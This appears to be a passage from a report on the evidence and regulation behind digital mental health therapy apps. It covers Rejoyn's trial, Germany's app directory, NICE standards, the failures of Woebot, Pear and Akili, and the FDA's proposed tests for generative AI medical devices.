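Otsuka tested it against a sham app that had a memory exercise with shapes but no therapy lessons. The trial randomised 386 patients and took place almost entirely by phone and video. Its main outcome was the change after six weeks on the Montgomery-Åsberg scale, on which a clinician rates depression from 0 to 60. The patients started at about 28.

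In the summary that Otsuka wrote and the FDA published, the main analysis covers the 354 patients who used their assigned app at least once and had at least one later depression score. Scores fell by 9.03 points with Rejoyn and by 7.25 with the sham, a difference of 1.78. The p-value was 0.057, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two apps worked equally well. Otsuka had set the limit at 0.049 in advance, so the trial missed its main target.

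A second analysis included all 386 patients, using statistical estimates for missing scores. It gave a difference of 2.12 points (p = 0.021), which would have met the target. One could reasonably prefer this analysis, because including everyone keeps the groups as they were randomised. But Otsuka's protocol had made the other analysis the main one, and accepting whichever succeeds gives a product two chances to pass.

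The choice of analysis matters less than the size of the benefit over the sham, which was about two points on a 60-point scale in both analyses. Patients who used the sham improved by 6.66 points in the full analysis, about three-quarters of the improvement with Rejoyn. Much of the improvement in both groups presumably came from time, antidepressants and regular contact with the trial staff, so without a sham group Rejoyn would have looked far more effective than it was.

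Otsuka also checked how many patients improved by at least 10 points, which it considered a meaningful change for an individual. In the main analysis, 45% did so with Rejoyn and 35% with the sham. At 8 points, which Otsuka also considered meaningful, the figures were 50% and 45%. Otsuka had not planned these comparisons before the trial, and it advises caution in interpreting them in its summary. By week 10, a month after treatment ended, the difference in average scores had shrunk to 1.03 points, which Otsuka did not consider clinically significant.

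Rejoyn has more in its favour than the missed target suggests. Patients' ratings of their own depression and investigators' ratings of overall severity both improved more with Rejoyn than with the sham, each with a p-value below 0.01. These results count as supporting evidence, although Otsuka did not correct for the number of outcomes it tested. The investigators attributed no adverse events to the app. A two-point benefit is also not unusual in this field. In trials submitted to the FDA, antidepressants beat placebo by about that much on average on the similar Hamilton scale, and Rejoyn's benefit came on top of an antidepressant.

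Otsuka could use the 510(k) route because reSET was already on sale. The FDA accepted reSET, a substance-use app, as the predicate for Otsuka's depression app because both deliver a computerised behavioural therapy for a psychiatric disorder. Otsuka still had to submit clinical data, which the special controls require. According to the FDA (2024), Otsuka applied in April 2023 and received clearance in March 2024. The FDA didn't discuss the missed target in its clearance letter.

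A clinician who relies on news coverage may never learn of it. Pharmacy Times' *Digital Therapeutic Shows Promise in Depression Care* reported a "significant improvement in depression symptoms" and said the FDA had authorised the app on the basis of the study.

Premarket approval would have been stricter, but it doesn't guarantee a large benefit either. In December 2025 the FDA approved the Flow FL-100, a headset that treats depression with a weak electrical current, according to the agency's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025). The headset's trial also had a sham control and met its main target. Among the 173 patients analysed, depression scores on the Hamilton scale fell by 2.3 points more after ten weeks with the working headset than with the sham, according to Innolitics' *Flow FL-100*. The Flow and Rejoyn trials used different scales, so their figures are not directly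 comparable, but neither product was dramatically better than its sham.

### Germany's directory of health apps

In the United States, FDA authorisation does not require insurers to pay for an app. Germany has a separate test for insurance coverage. Under a law passed in 2019, doctors and psychotherapists can prescribe apps from an official directory, and the statutory health insurers, which cover about nine in ten people, must pay for them. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM) decides which apps to list. An app must already be a certified medical device under European law and meet requirements on data protection and security.

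The maker also has to show a positive effect on care. This can be a medical benefit, such as better health, a shorter illness, longer survival or better quality of life. It can also be an improvement in how care works for the patient, such as easier access to treatment, better adherence, greater knowledge of their condition, or less time and effort spent managing it. An app could therefore qualify by helping people keep to their treatment plan, even if its maker had not shown that they became healthier.

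BfArM requires a study that compares people who use the app with people who do not. The comparison group may receive usual care or no treatment, and many makers have used a waiting list. Like the trial by Heinz and colleagues, such a study cannot separate the app's effect from the effects of expectation and attention. The FDA's outside advisers felt that waiting lists "may not be ideal" for trials of AI therapy devices, according to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025).

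A maker without a finished study can apply for a provisional listing. It must give BfArM preliminary data and a plan for a proper evaluation, and then has 12 months to produce the result. BfArM can extend this by up to another year. Insurers pay in the meantime, at a price the maker largely sets for the first year. Most apps in the directory were first listed this way.

By the end of 2024 BfArM had listed nearly 70 apps and removed about ten, some because they had not shown the expected benefit and others because the maker withdrew them. M-sense, a migraine app that doctors had been able to prescribe for more than a year, left the directory in 2022 after its trial failed to show that it reduced migraine days.

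The removals can be read in the system's favour, since BfArM does act on negative results. Patients also get promising apps sooner, and companies have a reason to run a trial because a successful one secures continued payment. But patients may use an app for months without benefit, and the insurers have objected to paying for unproven products. The difference between a provisional and a permanent listing matters a great deal to clinicians, and the directory shows which one each app has.

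### NICE's standards in the UK

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which treatments to use. It published its evidence standards framework for digital health technologies in 2019 and revised it in 2022. The framework is meant for the people who decide what the NHS should buy. It is not legally required, so a company can sell an app without meeting it.

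NICE asks for more evidence as the possible harm increases. The lowest level covers software that helps the health service run, such as a staff rota program. The next covers products that help people look after their own health, such as a blood pressure diary. The highest covers products that diagnose or treat a condition or guide decisions about care. For these, NICE expects a good comparative study, preferably against the care that NHS patients currently receive, and evidence that patients also benefit in ordinary use.

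The man's possible uses of ChatGPT would fall at different levels of such a scheme. Recording his blood pressure readings would need little evidence, while asking whether his swollen ankles are serious would need much more, even though he would use the same assistant for both. NICE classifies a product by its function, so a general assistant fits the framework badly unless someone first decides which function to assess.

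NICE also runs early-use assessments, formerly called early value assessments, for products that meet an important need but lack complete evidence. It can recommend that the NHS use such a product while the maker collects more data. In 2023 it did so for three digital therapies for adults with depression, including Deprexis, which also has a permanent place in the German directory. Patients were to use these therapies within NHS Talking Therapies, England's service for anxiety and depression, after an assessment by a clinician and with a practitioner's support. The recommendation would therefore not support giving a patient the software alone.

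### What a clinician can take from an authorisation

A clinician who recommends authorised therapy software knows what the patient will receive. Everyone who uses reSET works through the same lessons, and everyone who uses Rejoyn gets the same 18 exercises. Their makers can update these products, but must document design changes and go back to the FDA for some of them. The patient will therefore get much the same treatment as the trial participants did. A general assistant's replies vary, so a clinician can learn less from a trial of one about what the next patient will read.

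The indication also limits Rejoyn to adults with major depression who are taking antidepressants. The man in the surgery has no diagnosis of depression and takes only a blood pressure tablet, so Rejoyn is not authorised for him, and its trial included no one like him. His doctor would first have to find out whether he is depressed, which would be worth doing even if she never recommended an app.

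The maker's duties continue after the sale. Otsuka has to investigate faults in Rejoyn and report to the FDA any serious harm linked to it. The FDA does not apply these duties to the makers of general assistants. If ChatGPT gives a depressed man dangerous advice, his doctor can complain to OpenAI, but device law doesn't require OpenAI to tell the FDA.

Authorisation does not show that the benefit is large or lasting, or that the product is better than the alternatives a doctor could offer. Otsuka, for example, tested Rejoyn only against a sham version. A doctor can look up a product's decision summary in the FDA's public database and check the comparator, the main outcome and how long the researchers followed the patients.

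## What happened to Woebot, Pear and Akili

Pear, which made reSET, and Akili, which made EndeavorRx, both won FDA authorisation, and both failed commercially within six years of it. Woebot, the best-known therapy chatbot before ChatGPT, never got authorisation for any product, and its founder closed the app in 2025. The three companies' trials and accounts only partly support the conclusion that regulation drove out the products with evidence and left patients with those that had none.

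### Woebot

Woebot began on Facebook Messenger in 2017, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). It came before large language models, and its conversations followed a decision tree instead. Woebot compared itself to a "choose your own adventure self-help book". It asked what was going on and how the user felt, then offered a short video or word game that taught an idea from cognitive behavioural therapy, such as how to spot an exaggerated negative thought. Users could type freely at some points, and the software classified what they wrote to choose the next branch. The script could not cover everything a user might raise, but the company knew in advance what its chatbot could say.

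Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile ran the first trial of Woebot, which Alison Darcy founded, and reported it in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults* (2017). They randomly assigned 70 students who said they had symptoms of depression or anxiety, 34 to talk to Woebot for two weeks and 36 to receive a link to a government e-book on depression in college students. Afterwards, the Woebot group averaged 11.1 on a 27-point depression questionnaire and the e-book group 13.7, an effect size of 0.44. Anxiety scores did not differ between the groups.

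An e-book doesn't send messages or prompt replies, so some of the difference could have come from daily attention. The students also knew which group they were in, and 31% of the e-book group dropped out, compared with 9% of the Woebot group. It was a reasonable first study, but a clinician could not have based a recommendation on it.

Laura Eltahawy and colleagues, who had no tie to the company, later ran a harder test. They compared Woebot with ELIZA (a 1960s program that mostly rephrases what the user types), a journalling app and reading material on depression, according to Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry. After two weeks the students had improved on average, and the four groups did not differ. However, only 65 of the 120 recruits provided full data, leaving 14 to 18 people in each group. With groups that small, a study can reliably detect only a very large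 difference, of nearly a full standard deviation. These results don't settle whether Woebot works better than ELIZA, but they make the first result look less secure.

The review *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* describes a trial with a more favourable result. Four weeks of Woebot were noninferior to a clinician-led therapy group, meaning that any shortfall stayed within a set margin. The reviewers found no effect size or significance test for this result.

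Woebot Health tried to develop a medical product for postpartum depression. In May 2021 it announced that the FDA had given this program, WB001, a Breakthrough Device designation. The FDA grants the designation on early promise, before a company has proved that its product works. It gives the company more contact with the agency during development and priority review afterwards (Sternberg, 2021).

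Woebot Health then started a pivotal trial, the main trial a company submits to the FDA. pharmaphorum's *DTx for women's mental health* described it as a double-blind, randomised study of women who had given birth in the previous three months. The trial began on 16 November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and stopped on 10 May 2023. Trials.co, which republishes the official trial registry, lists the reason as "Internal company decision". Another copy of the record, on Syfrah, lists seven participants. If that number is right, the company stopped the trial long before it could learn whether WB001 worked.

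A second trial in new mothers, of a related program, got further. *Woebot for Postpartum Mood and Anxiety* (Ajayi, Kueper and colleagues, 2026) analysed 267 participants. The trial had planned for 450, but Woebot Health ended enrolment early. According to the paper, the company wanted results sooner, and the trial had already met its target for including under-represented groups.

Half the women used Woebot for eight weeks and half were put on a waiting list. Users rated the program highly and opened it on a median of nine days. Among the 97 women who had depressive symptoms at the start, scores on a 24-point questionnaire fell by 0.7 with Woebot and did not change on the waiting list. The effect size was only 0.16, even though comparison with a waiting list usually makes a product look more effective. Stress fell by a statistically significant amount more in the Woebot group. With so few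 depressed participants, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit for depression, but its results are no reason to assume one. A clinician relying on these women's ratings would have overestimated how much the program helped with depression.

Woebot Health also built a version that used a language model. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience*, gave 160 adults either the generative or the scripted version for two weeks in October 2023. Satisfaction was similar. Company staff read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke their rules against diagnosing, giving medical advice or straying off topic. But one reply told a user who felt hungover that this "can mean having a good time and creating memories". The trial measured satisfaction, use and safety, so it cannot show whether either version relieved symptoms.

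In April 2025 Woebot Health told users that its app would close on 30 June. Alison Darcy, the company's founder, attributed the closure to the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements (Aguilar, 2025, *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*). She also pointed out that the FDA had given developers no guidance on testing products built on language models. *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (STAT, 2025) reports her broader complaint that AI is moving faster than the FDA can regulate it. Nine people stayed at the company to work on a new product that will avoid the FDA.

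The app that closed had never needed the FDA's permission, though. The Digital Medicine Society's *Woebot Case Study* notes that the agency had not evaluated Woebot's products for adults, adolescents or mothers. No regulator ordered the app off the market. The cost of authorisation ended the company's plan to sell a prescription treatment, and Darcy decided the app was not worth continuing without one.

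A competitor did get a product for the same condition, postpartum depression, cleared by the FDA. Curio Digital Therapeutics tested its MamaLift Plus app against a sham in a double-blind trial. Dixit, Malladi and colleagues (2025), all from the company, published the trial in *Evaluating the Efficacy of MamaLift Plus Digital Therapeutic Mobile App*. Depression scores improved by a clinically meaningful amount in 82 of 95 women with the app (86%) and 11 of 46 with the sham (24%), according to the MGH Center for Women's Mental Health's *FDA Clears Digital Therapeutic for the Treatment of Postpartum Depression*. That gap is far bigger than the one Otsuka found for Rejoyn, and researchers outside Curio need to confirm it. But the clearance shows that an app of this kind could meet the FDA's requirements.

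### Pear and Akili

Pear Therapeutics and Akili Interactive got the authorisation that Woebot Health did not. Each then went public by merging with a special-purpose acquisition company, a shell firm that raises money from investors to buy a private business. The figures below come from Rychlewski (2023), In Vivo's *Pear Bankruptcy Filing Highlights Reimbursement Barriers for Digital Therapeutics*, MD+DI's *Pear Therapeutics' Four-Way Slice*, HLTH (2024) and Fierce Biotech's *ADHD game developer Akili Interactive to be taken private, after $34M sale*.

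| | Pear | Akili |
|---|---|---|
| First FDA authorisation | 2017 | 2020 |
| Value around the time it went public | $1.6 billion | about $1 billion |
| Money raised by going public | $175 million | $163 million |
| Revenue in 2022 | $12.7 million | $323,000 |
| Final sale price | $6.05 million | $34 million |

Pear had three authorised products by then, reSET, reSET-O and Somryst, a program for insomnia. In 2022 it spent more than $136 million, over ten times its revenue. It forecast revenue of more than $27 million for 2023 but withdrew the forecast in March and filed for bankruptcy on 7 April. mHealthIntelligence's *Digital Therapeutics Provider Files for Bankruptcy, Cuts 92% of Workforce* reported that Pear laid off 170 people and stopped accepting new prescriptions and providing refills. According to ElevenFlo's summary of the court papers, Pear had about $5 million in cash and owed $30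 million on a loan.

Four companies bought Pear's assets in May. Nox Health paid $3.9 million for Somryst, BioWorld reported, and Click Therapeutics offered $70,000 for the patents behind Pear's software platform.

Pear's chief executive, Corey McCann, blamed insurers. As MedCity News reported, he wrote that doctors readily prescribed the products and patients used them, but that insurers could refuse to pay even for treatments that were effective and saved money. If he is right, low prescribing was not Pear's main problem. But he had an obvious interest in blaming someone outside the company, and it is impossible to tell from revenue alone whether doctors weren't prescribing the products or insurers weren't paying for them.

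An insurer has to decide whether a product is worth its price compared with what the insurer already covers, and FDA authorisation does not settle that. reSET's gain in abstinence was worthwhile, but some of it may have come from the prizes in its trial, and a clinic could offer prizes without buying software. So an insurer could have accepted the FDA's decision and still declined to pay.

Akili had the same trouble with insurers and tried to do without them. It cut nearly a third of its staff in January 2023. In June it launched EndeavorOTC, a version for adults, at $129.99 a year without a prescription. Relaxed pandemic rules on some digital health products allowed this, according to BioPharma Dive. On 13 September Akili announced that it would give up prescription sales altogether, as Citeline's *Akili Turns Heel, Goes ‘All In’ On OTC Model* reported. The chief executive, Eddie Martucci,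 told investors that selling directly removed "reliance on intermediaries".

Akili's revenue rose to $1.7 million in 2023, with 70% coming from the adult version. Then Akili spent less on advertising, and quarterly revenue fell from $749,000 to $383,000. In April 2024 the company said it would lay off 46% of its remaining staff. Its Japanese partner, Shionogi, agreed to pay $10.5 million in place of future royalties on the Japanese version, according to Axios' *Digital therapeutics firm Akili to cut 50% of workforce, weigh options* (2024). Virtual Therapeutics, which makes virtual reality software, bought the remaining company.

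In Akili's last year, anyone willing to pay $130 could buy the game without a prescription or insurance cover, yet sales still depended heavily on advertising. Insurers' refusal to pay therefore cannot fully explain the failure. The weak evidence for the children's version, a small gain on a computerised attention test, probably mattered too.

### Payment since 2025

Payment in the United States has improved since then, but too late for either company. Since January 2025, Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people, has had billing codes that let clinicians charge for supplying digital mental health treatment software and for the time they spend each month managing a patient's use of it. The codes cover FDA-authorised behavioural therapy software of the kind that began with reSET, and the clinician has to use it as part of a treatment plan. Medicare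 left the price of the software to its regional contractors instead of setting a national one.

Private insurers do not have to follow Medicare, which covers few new mothers or children with ADHD. But the codes give authorisation a commercial value it lacked when Pear was selling reSET. Under these codes, Medicare will not pay for time spent helping a patient use ChatGPT for low mood, and it would not have paid for the Woebot app either.

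### Therapy apps sold as wellness products

Other companies have offered generative chatbots for emotional support without seeking authorisation. The best documented is Ash. Slingshot AI's *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy* announced it in July 2025 as a free app, after 18 months of development and with $93 million in total funding. That November, in slides for the FDA's advisers, Slingshot AI described Ash as a "consumer wellbeing app" for everyday struggles and quoted its website, which says that Ash isn't designed to treat, track or diagnose disorders. The launch announcement's claim that Ash was designed for therapy appears to conflict with the slides, which matters because the FDA can use a company's advertising as evidence of intent.

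Ash was more exposed in the UK because the regulator there takes the position that a language model directed towards medical purposes is probably a medical device. Slingshot withdrew it from the UK in January 2026 after months of talks with regulators. The chief executive told users there was no clear regulatory pathway for wellbeing products like Ash, according to slides by Coder of the Society for Digital Mental Health. In a company survey of former UK users, 27% said they had turned to general-purpose AI and 26% said they were using no support at all. Slingshot had an interest in showing that the withdrawal did harm, and the slides don't include the number of respondents.

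The evidence for Ash is weaker than the evidence for Woebot, though it looks better at first. Slingshot told the FDA's advisers that over ten weeks 72% of users became less lonely and 75% felt more socially connected. The study behind these numbers had about 300 participants and no comparison group. Independent experts told Aguilar (2025), in *Therapy chatbot study lands with a thud*, that the study was an important step but had numerous limitations, and he concluded that "it doesn't prove anything". Even a consultant to Slingshot wrote in The Hemingway Report's *Reflections on Slingshot's Real World Study* that the design could not show that Ash caused the improvement.

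Later studies are larger but have a similar problem. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) covers 1,284 users who completed one survey in their first week and another in week four. It leaves out anyone who gave up on Ash and skipped the second survey, the people Ash was least likely to have helped. *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026) relies on users comparing their mental health with six months earlier, so its results depend on memory and on who is still using the app. Woebot's 0.16 against a waiting list is a better guide to what a chatbot does than the more impressive-looking 72% of users feeling less lonely, because it comes from a randomised comparison.

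Yara AI, another therapy platform, closed in November 2025 for a different reason, citing safety concerns. Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025) reported that co-founder Joe Braidwood said AI becomes "dangerous" when someone in crisis or with deep trauma reaches out to it. He had tried to train chatbots with help from mental health experts and decided that this was not enough.

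Some US states passed laws on AI therapy apps in 2025, but app developers and mental health advocates told the Associated Press that the resulting patchwork does not protect users well enough (Fortune, 2025).

### Did regulation drive out the tested products?

Coder argues that makers of purpose-built tools pay for testing and then risk losing the market over ambiguous rules, while general assistants face no meaningful enforcement. Woebot is the best case for this argument. It had several randomised trials, and its founder blamed the FDA's requirements for its shutdown. ChatGPT, which had to meet none of them, is still available. After Ash withdrew from the UK, about a quarter of the users surveyed went to general assistants instead.

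Pear and Akili do not fit this account. They had already paid for their trials and obtained authorisation, so they should have done well if regulation were the main obstacle. Both said that insurers would not pay, as Rock Health's *Akili jumps the counter* noted. Dozens of apps have entered Germany's directory, where insurers have to pay. That supports the payment explanation, although the directory's looser evidence rules also make entry cheaper.

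Free assistants can't have done much damage to Pear, whose costs were already ten times its revenue in the year ChatGPT came out, or to Akili, which sold a video game. They may well have hurt Woebot, because anyone who wanted to talk to a chatbot at night now had a far more fluent one. But Darcy's published complaint was that AI had moved faster than the FDA, not that users had left for ChatGPT.

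The cost of evidence and the lack of payment made each other worse. A company has to pay for a sham-controlled trial years before it can bill anyone. If insurers then decline to pay, the company has gained little more than the right to make a claim about its product, and a competitor that makes no claim avoids the expense. Reliable payment would make the trials worth running even under the present rules, while looser rules without payment would mostly produce more products like Ash.

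Woebot's closure is no reason to trust ChatGPT more. The man with low mood has lost access to a predictable, scripted program that probably carried little risk, but judging by the trials, it was not a strong treatment for depression.

Darcy's narrower complaint, that guidance was missing, has held up better. When she closed Woebot, the FDA had not told developers how to test a therapy product built on a language model, and by September 2026 it had still not authorised any generative AI product for a mental health condition.

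## The tests the FDA has proposed for generative AI devices

Four months after Woebot's app closed, the FDA asked a committee of outside experts what a therapy product built on a language model should have to prove. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI in all kinds of medical devices. ChatGPT does not have to pass any of the proposed tests as long as OpenAI does not sell it as a device. The tests are still useful to a clinician because they are the FDA's most detailed account so far of how software that answers in open-ended text can go wrong.

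### The committee's hypothetical chatbot

The Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025 and discussed a hypothetical case. A patient diagnosed with major depression is sometimes tearful because of stress and keeps refusing therapy, but would try software. The doctor can prescribe a chatbot that imitates a conversation with a human therapist. The patient would use it alone at home, with no other therapy.

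Members thought such a product could reach people earlier, especially in rural areas with few therapists, according to the FDA's summary of the meeting. Many of their conditions concerned the care around the chatbot. They said a clinician should examine the patient first, partly because substance use or a metabolic illness can cause the same symptoms, and that doctor and patient should have a plan in case the symptoms get worse.

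Members wanted trials to measure outcomes suited to the condition, including patients' own reports, and to recruit people like those who would use the product in practice. The analysis should count harms and false negatives (cases the product should have caught but missed). They also noted that researchers have a limited understanding of how the time patients spend with such a product relates to whether they get better. A maker's figures on heavy use are therefore weak evidence of benefit.

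According to the legal news site Mondaq, members favoured randomised trials with follow-up long enough to show whether a benefit lasts, and measures of quality of life as well as symptom questionnaires. EndeavorRx would have had difficulty showing a benefit on quality of life, since its randomised trial found no clear gain in children's daily functioning.

Once the product is on sale, the maker should keep collecting the same kinds of data and watch for the product drifting from its intended use. The prescriber should be able to see how the patient is using the product. The label should state that the chatbot is not a human therapist, warn about overuse, give crisis contacts and explain how the maker showed that the product works. Several members also wanted the label to name the foundation model.

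The FDA then asked about harder versions of the case, in which the maker wants to sell the chatbot without a prescription, then to let it diagnose and treat people who have never seen a clinician about their mood, then to cover several conditions at once. Panel members were more comfortable with mild symptoms than with moderate or severe depression. They thought a trial might have to show that the autonomous version does as well as one with a clinician involved, and they wanted investigators independent of the maker to run the trial. For children, they wanted a separate trial design for each age group. Craven (2025), in *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel*, wrote that members "seemed shocked and, at times, lost for words" over the agency's questions.

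If the man with low mood uses ChatGPT for support, his situation is closer to the last version of the case, which worried the committee most, than to the first. Nobody has diagnosed him, no prescriber can see the conversations, and ChatGPT will discuss any condition he raises.

### The discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA's device centre published a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions and invited comments until 19 October. Many people in the industry had expected draft guidance instead, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

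FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper, not guidance or draft guidance. On its web page for the paper, the agency says it is not proposing any change of policy or telling companies what evidence to submit. The fullest outside account is *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a firm that sells help with FDA submissions. That account points out that RAPS called the paper draft guidance on the day it came out, so clinicians may see the same mistake elsewhere.

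Formal rules could be months or years away. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in general in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance followed years later.

The paper covers only software that is legally a medical device. The FDA acknowledges that many uses of generative AI in health care may fall outside its focus, but Covington notes that the agency does not say which. The agency is also not a neutral judge of the technology. In its press release, it tied the paper to the Trump administration's aim of using AI to bring medical products to market faster.

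### The two-axis risk grid

The FDA's first idea is to rate each function of a product on two scales.

One scale is how far the software directs or takes action. At the lowest level, it gives non-directive information, such as a heart disease risk score. At the next level, it gives information that directs action, such as telling someone to go to the emergency department. Then it acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the highest level it acts alone. The other scale is how much harm relying on a wrong answer could cause, from limited to severe.

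Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the grid. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or on how to adjust an insulin dose, ranks high even though the software only supplies words. Among AIs that act by themselves, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid with the standard method of rating device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. People have fewer chances to catch software's mistakes when it acts more independently.

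Some details matter more for chatbots than the grid. An answer becomes more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even if it avoids words such as "should" and "recommend". Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make the answer less directive. OpenAI's disclaimers help keep ChatGPT outside device law, but on this view they would do little to lower the risk of a particular answer.

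The FDA may also rate a function riskier when patients use it, because they are less able to check the output. It would judge long conversations by how they realistically develop, since a chat that begins with general information can end with instructions.

It would count both advice that is too urgent and advice that is not urgent enough. Suppose 1,000 people ask an app about swollen ankles and 20 of them need urgent care. An app that sends everyone to hospital misses none of the 20, but it sends 980 people there unnecessarily. Those people lose time, worry needlessly, and may ignore the next warning.

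The FDA has not placed any general assistant on the grid. The placements below are this report's own, for four ways the man with high blood pressure and low mood might use one.

| Use | How far the answer directs him | Harm if the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Putting the amlodipine leaflet into plainer words | Gives information | Limited, because he can check it against the leaflet |
| Explaining his kidney blood test | Gives information, until it suggests what to do about his tablets | Moderate, because he cannot check it and may be falsely reassured |
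| Asking whether his swollen ankles can wait three months | Directs action | Severe if the cause is heart failure |
| Talking about his low mood most nights | Gives information at first, but may start to direct him over the weeks | Severe if he becomes suicidal and the assistant misses it |

The first use stays in one place on the grid, but the blood test and the nightly conversations can move towards the dangerous corner without the man opening another app or noticing a change. The grid works best for a product with a few defined functions, and one person's uses of a general assistant can cover most of it in an evening.

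The FDA has also not explained how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to device classes I, II and III. Covington counts both among the main open questions.

### Ten things to benchmark

Makers can test ordinary software fairly thoroughly because it accepts a limited range of inputs. A chatbot accepts anything a patient types and may answer differently each time. Digital Health Insights quotes the FDA's view that methods made for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit chatbots. The agency therefore borrows from medical training, in which examiners test a range of skills rather than every case a doctor might meet, and senior doctors then watch her work.

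The equivalent of the examination is a set of benchmarks with ten elements in four groups. The fourth group applies only to software that carries out tasks, such as ordering a test.

| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger | How soon it urges care as a conversation develops, and whether it is too calm or too alarming |
| Safety | Staying within its role | Whether trickery, emotional pressure or a long chat pulls it off course, and whether it refuses reasonable requests |
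| Safety | Admitting uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions and patients who need special care |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Whether it asks follow-up questions and considers enough causes before settling on one |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions and implausible values |
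| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Plain language, empathy, coercive wording and whether users rely on it too much |
| Generalisability | Consistency | Repeated runs, different wordings and long conversations |
| Generalisability | Subgroups | Performance across demographic groups, dialects, accents and levels of literacy |
| Agentic | Acting safely | Whether it notices errors in its tools and stops for a human before an irreversible step |

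Several of these tests would catch faults that a doctor can't find by asking the chatbot one question. If the man first mentions his ankles and only five messages later adds that he gets breathless lying down, which can be a sign of heart failure, a good assistant should respond with more urgency. A benchmark of single questions wouldn't test that. A better benchmark would also run the conversation many times, with wording typical of both good and poor writers.

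The FDA would test the finished product as patients will use it, instead of the foundation model alone. The company's instructions, its safety filters and the documents the model searches can all change the answers. A wellness app therefore needs its own test results, even if the model it runs on has been tested. The free and paid versions of a general assistant need separate tests for the same reason.

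The maker would have to fix the scoring and the pass mark before testing. Otherwise it could choose whichever analysis looked best afterwards, which is the danger with Rejoyn's two analyses. Graders, including language models used as graders, should be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. OpenAI's grading of its own models would not meet that standard.

A high score on a public benchmark may reflect memorisation if the questions were in the model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Benchmarks also become saturated when most models score near the top, so the scores no longer distinguish between them. The FDA asks whether independent organisations could keep secret test sets and run some of the tests. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the agency cites its existing scheme for accrediting testing laboratories as a possible template. Shared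 tests would let reviewers compare products directly, and clinicians could do the same if the results were published.

### Five ways to confirm the results in practice

The FDA accepts that benchmarks may not show how a device will perform with real patients. It lists five ways to check performance, each of which is more rigorous and exposes patients to the product more than the one before. An app that tells people how urgently to seek care for swollen ankles can serve as an example.

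The maker could start with a retrospective evaluation, giving the app old messages from real patients and comparing its advice with their eventual diagnoses. In a shadow deployment, the app would read new messages as they arrive, but staff would record its advice without using it in anyone's care. Trained actors could then play patients with swollen ankles to test how the app handles a live conversation. Next, clinicians could judge its advice on real cases, with or without knowing where it came from. Finally, the maker could run a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial, that enrols patients and follows them as they use the app.

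The first four methods test whether the app gives good advice. They cannot show whether patients follow it or end up healthier. In a shadow deployment, for instance, no patient sees the advice. A prospective study with a comparison group can show both, but the FDA states that confirmation "might not require a prospective clinical study in every case". A future generative AI device could therefore reach patients with much weaker evidence of benefit than Otsuka had to collect for Rejoyn.

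That would be reasonable for the leaflet, and perhaps even for the ankles, where the product is meant to give correct advice that is already known to help. It would not be enough for low mood, because the conversation itself is supposed to help, and only a comparison between groups of patients can show whether it does.

The FDA has not settled what these devices should be compared with. Where a question has no single right answer, it suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians who agree on the standard of care, or with a typical clinician. It also asks whether some devices should be compared with the care patients would otherwise get, which could mean a long wait or no care at all. A device could do better than no care but worse than a doctor, so a clinician would need to know which comparison its maker used. Tests done before a prospective study may also lack traditional measures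 of effectiveness, and the FDA asks how large these tests should be.

### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after it

In the paper, the FDA asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the maker monitors it more closely after sale. It describes three kinds of monitoring. The maker could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and whenever the model or other components change. Independent clinicians could grade samples of real conversations. Analysts could watch for drift, a gradual fall in performance as the patients or the software change. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of this work, and how to check them.

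A writer at Innolitics has argued for this trade since 2024, and he makes a good case. A study before sale tests one version of the model on one group of people, months before launch, and its cost can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. Monitoring continues as the product changes and can catch failures that nobody predicted. He has a financial interest, since he sells this kind of work to device makers, but Woebot Health's abandoned trial and Pear's bankruptcy lend some support to his point about cost.

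Accepting monitoring after release in place of evidence beforehand works better for safety than for benefit. Doctors reviewing a sample of conversations can spot a dangerous answer, but they can't tell whether a man who feels better would have felt better anyway. Slingshot AI's follow-up data for Ash had the same weakness. If the FDA lets a therapy chatbot onto the market with little evidence that it works, monitoring alone is unlikely to supply that evidence later.

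There is also reason to doubt that the FDA will go through with it. Lenz points out that the agency's guidance already allows data collected after sale to settle remaining questions about effectiveness, but that in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept such data.

Many device makers will build on a foundation model from a company such as OpenAI or Google, and may know little about how it was trained or when it will change. The FDA suggests a voluntary master file, in which the developer would give the agency confidential information on the model's design, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care and its results for different groups of patients, along with the developer's commitments to announce updates. Device makers could then refer to the file in their own applications, with the developer's permission.

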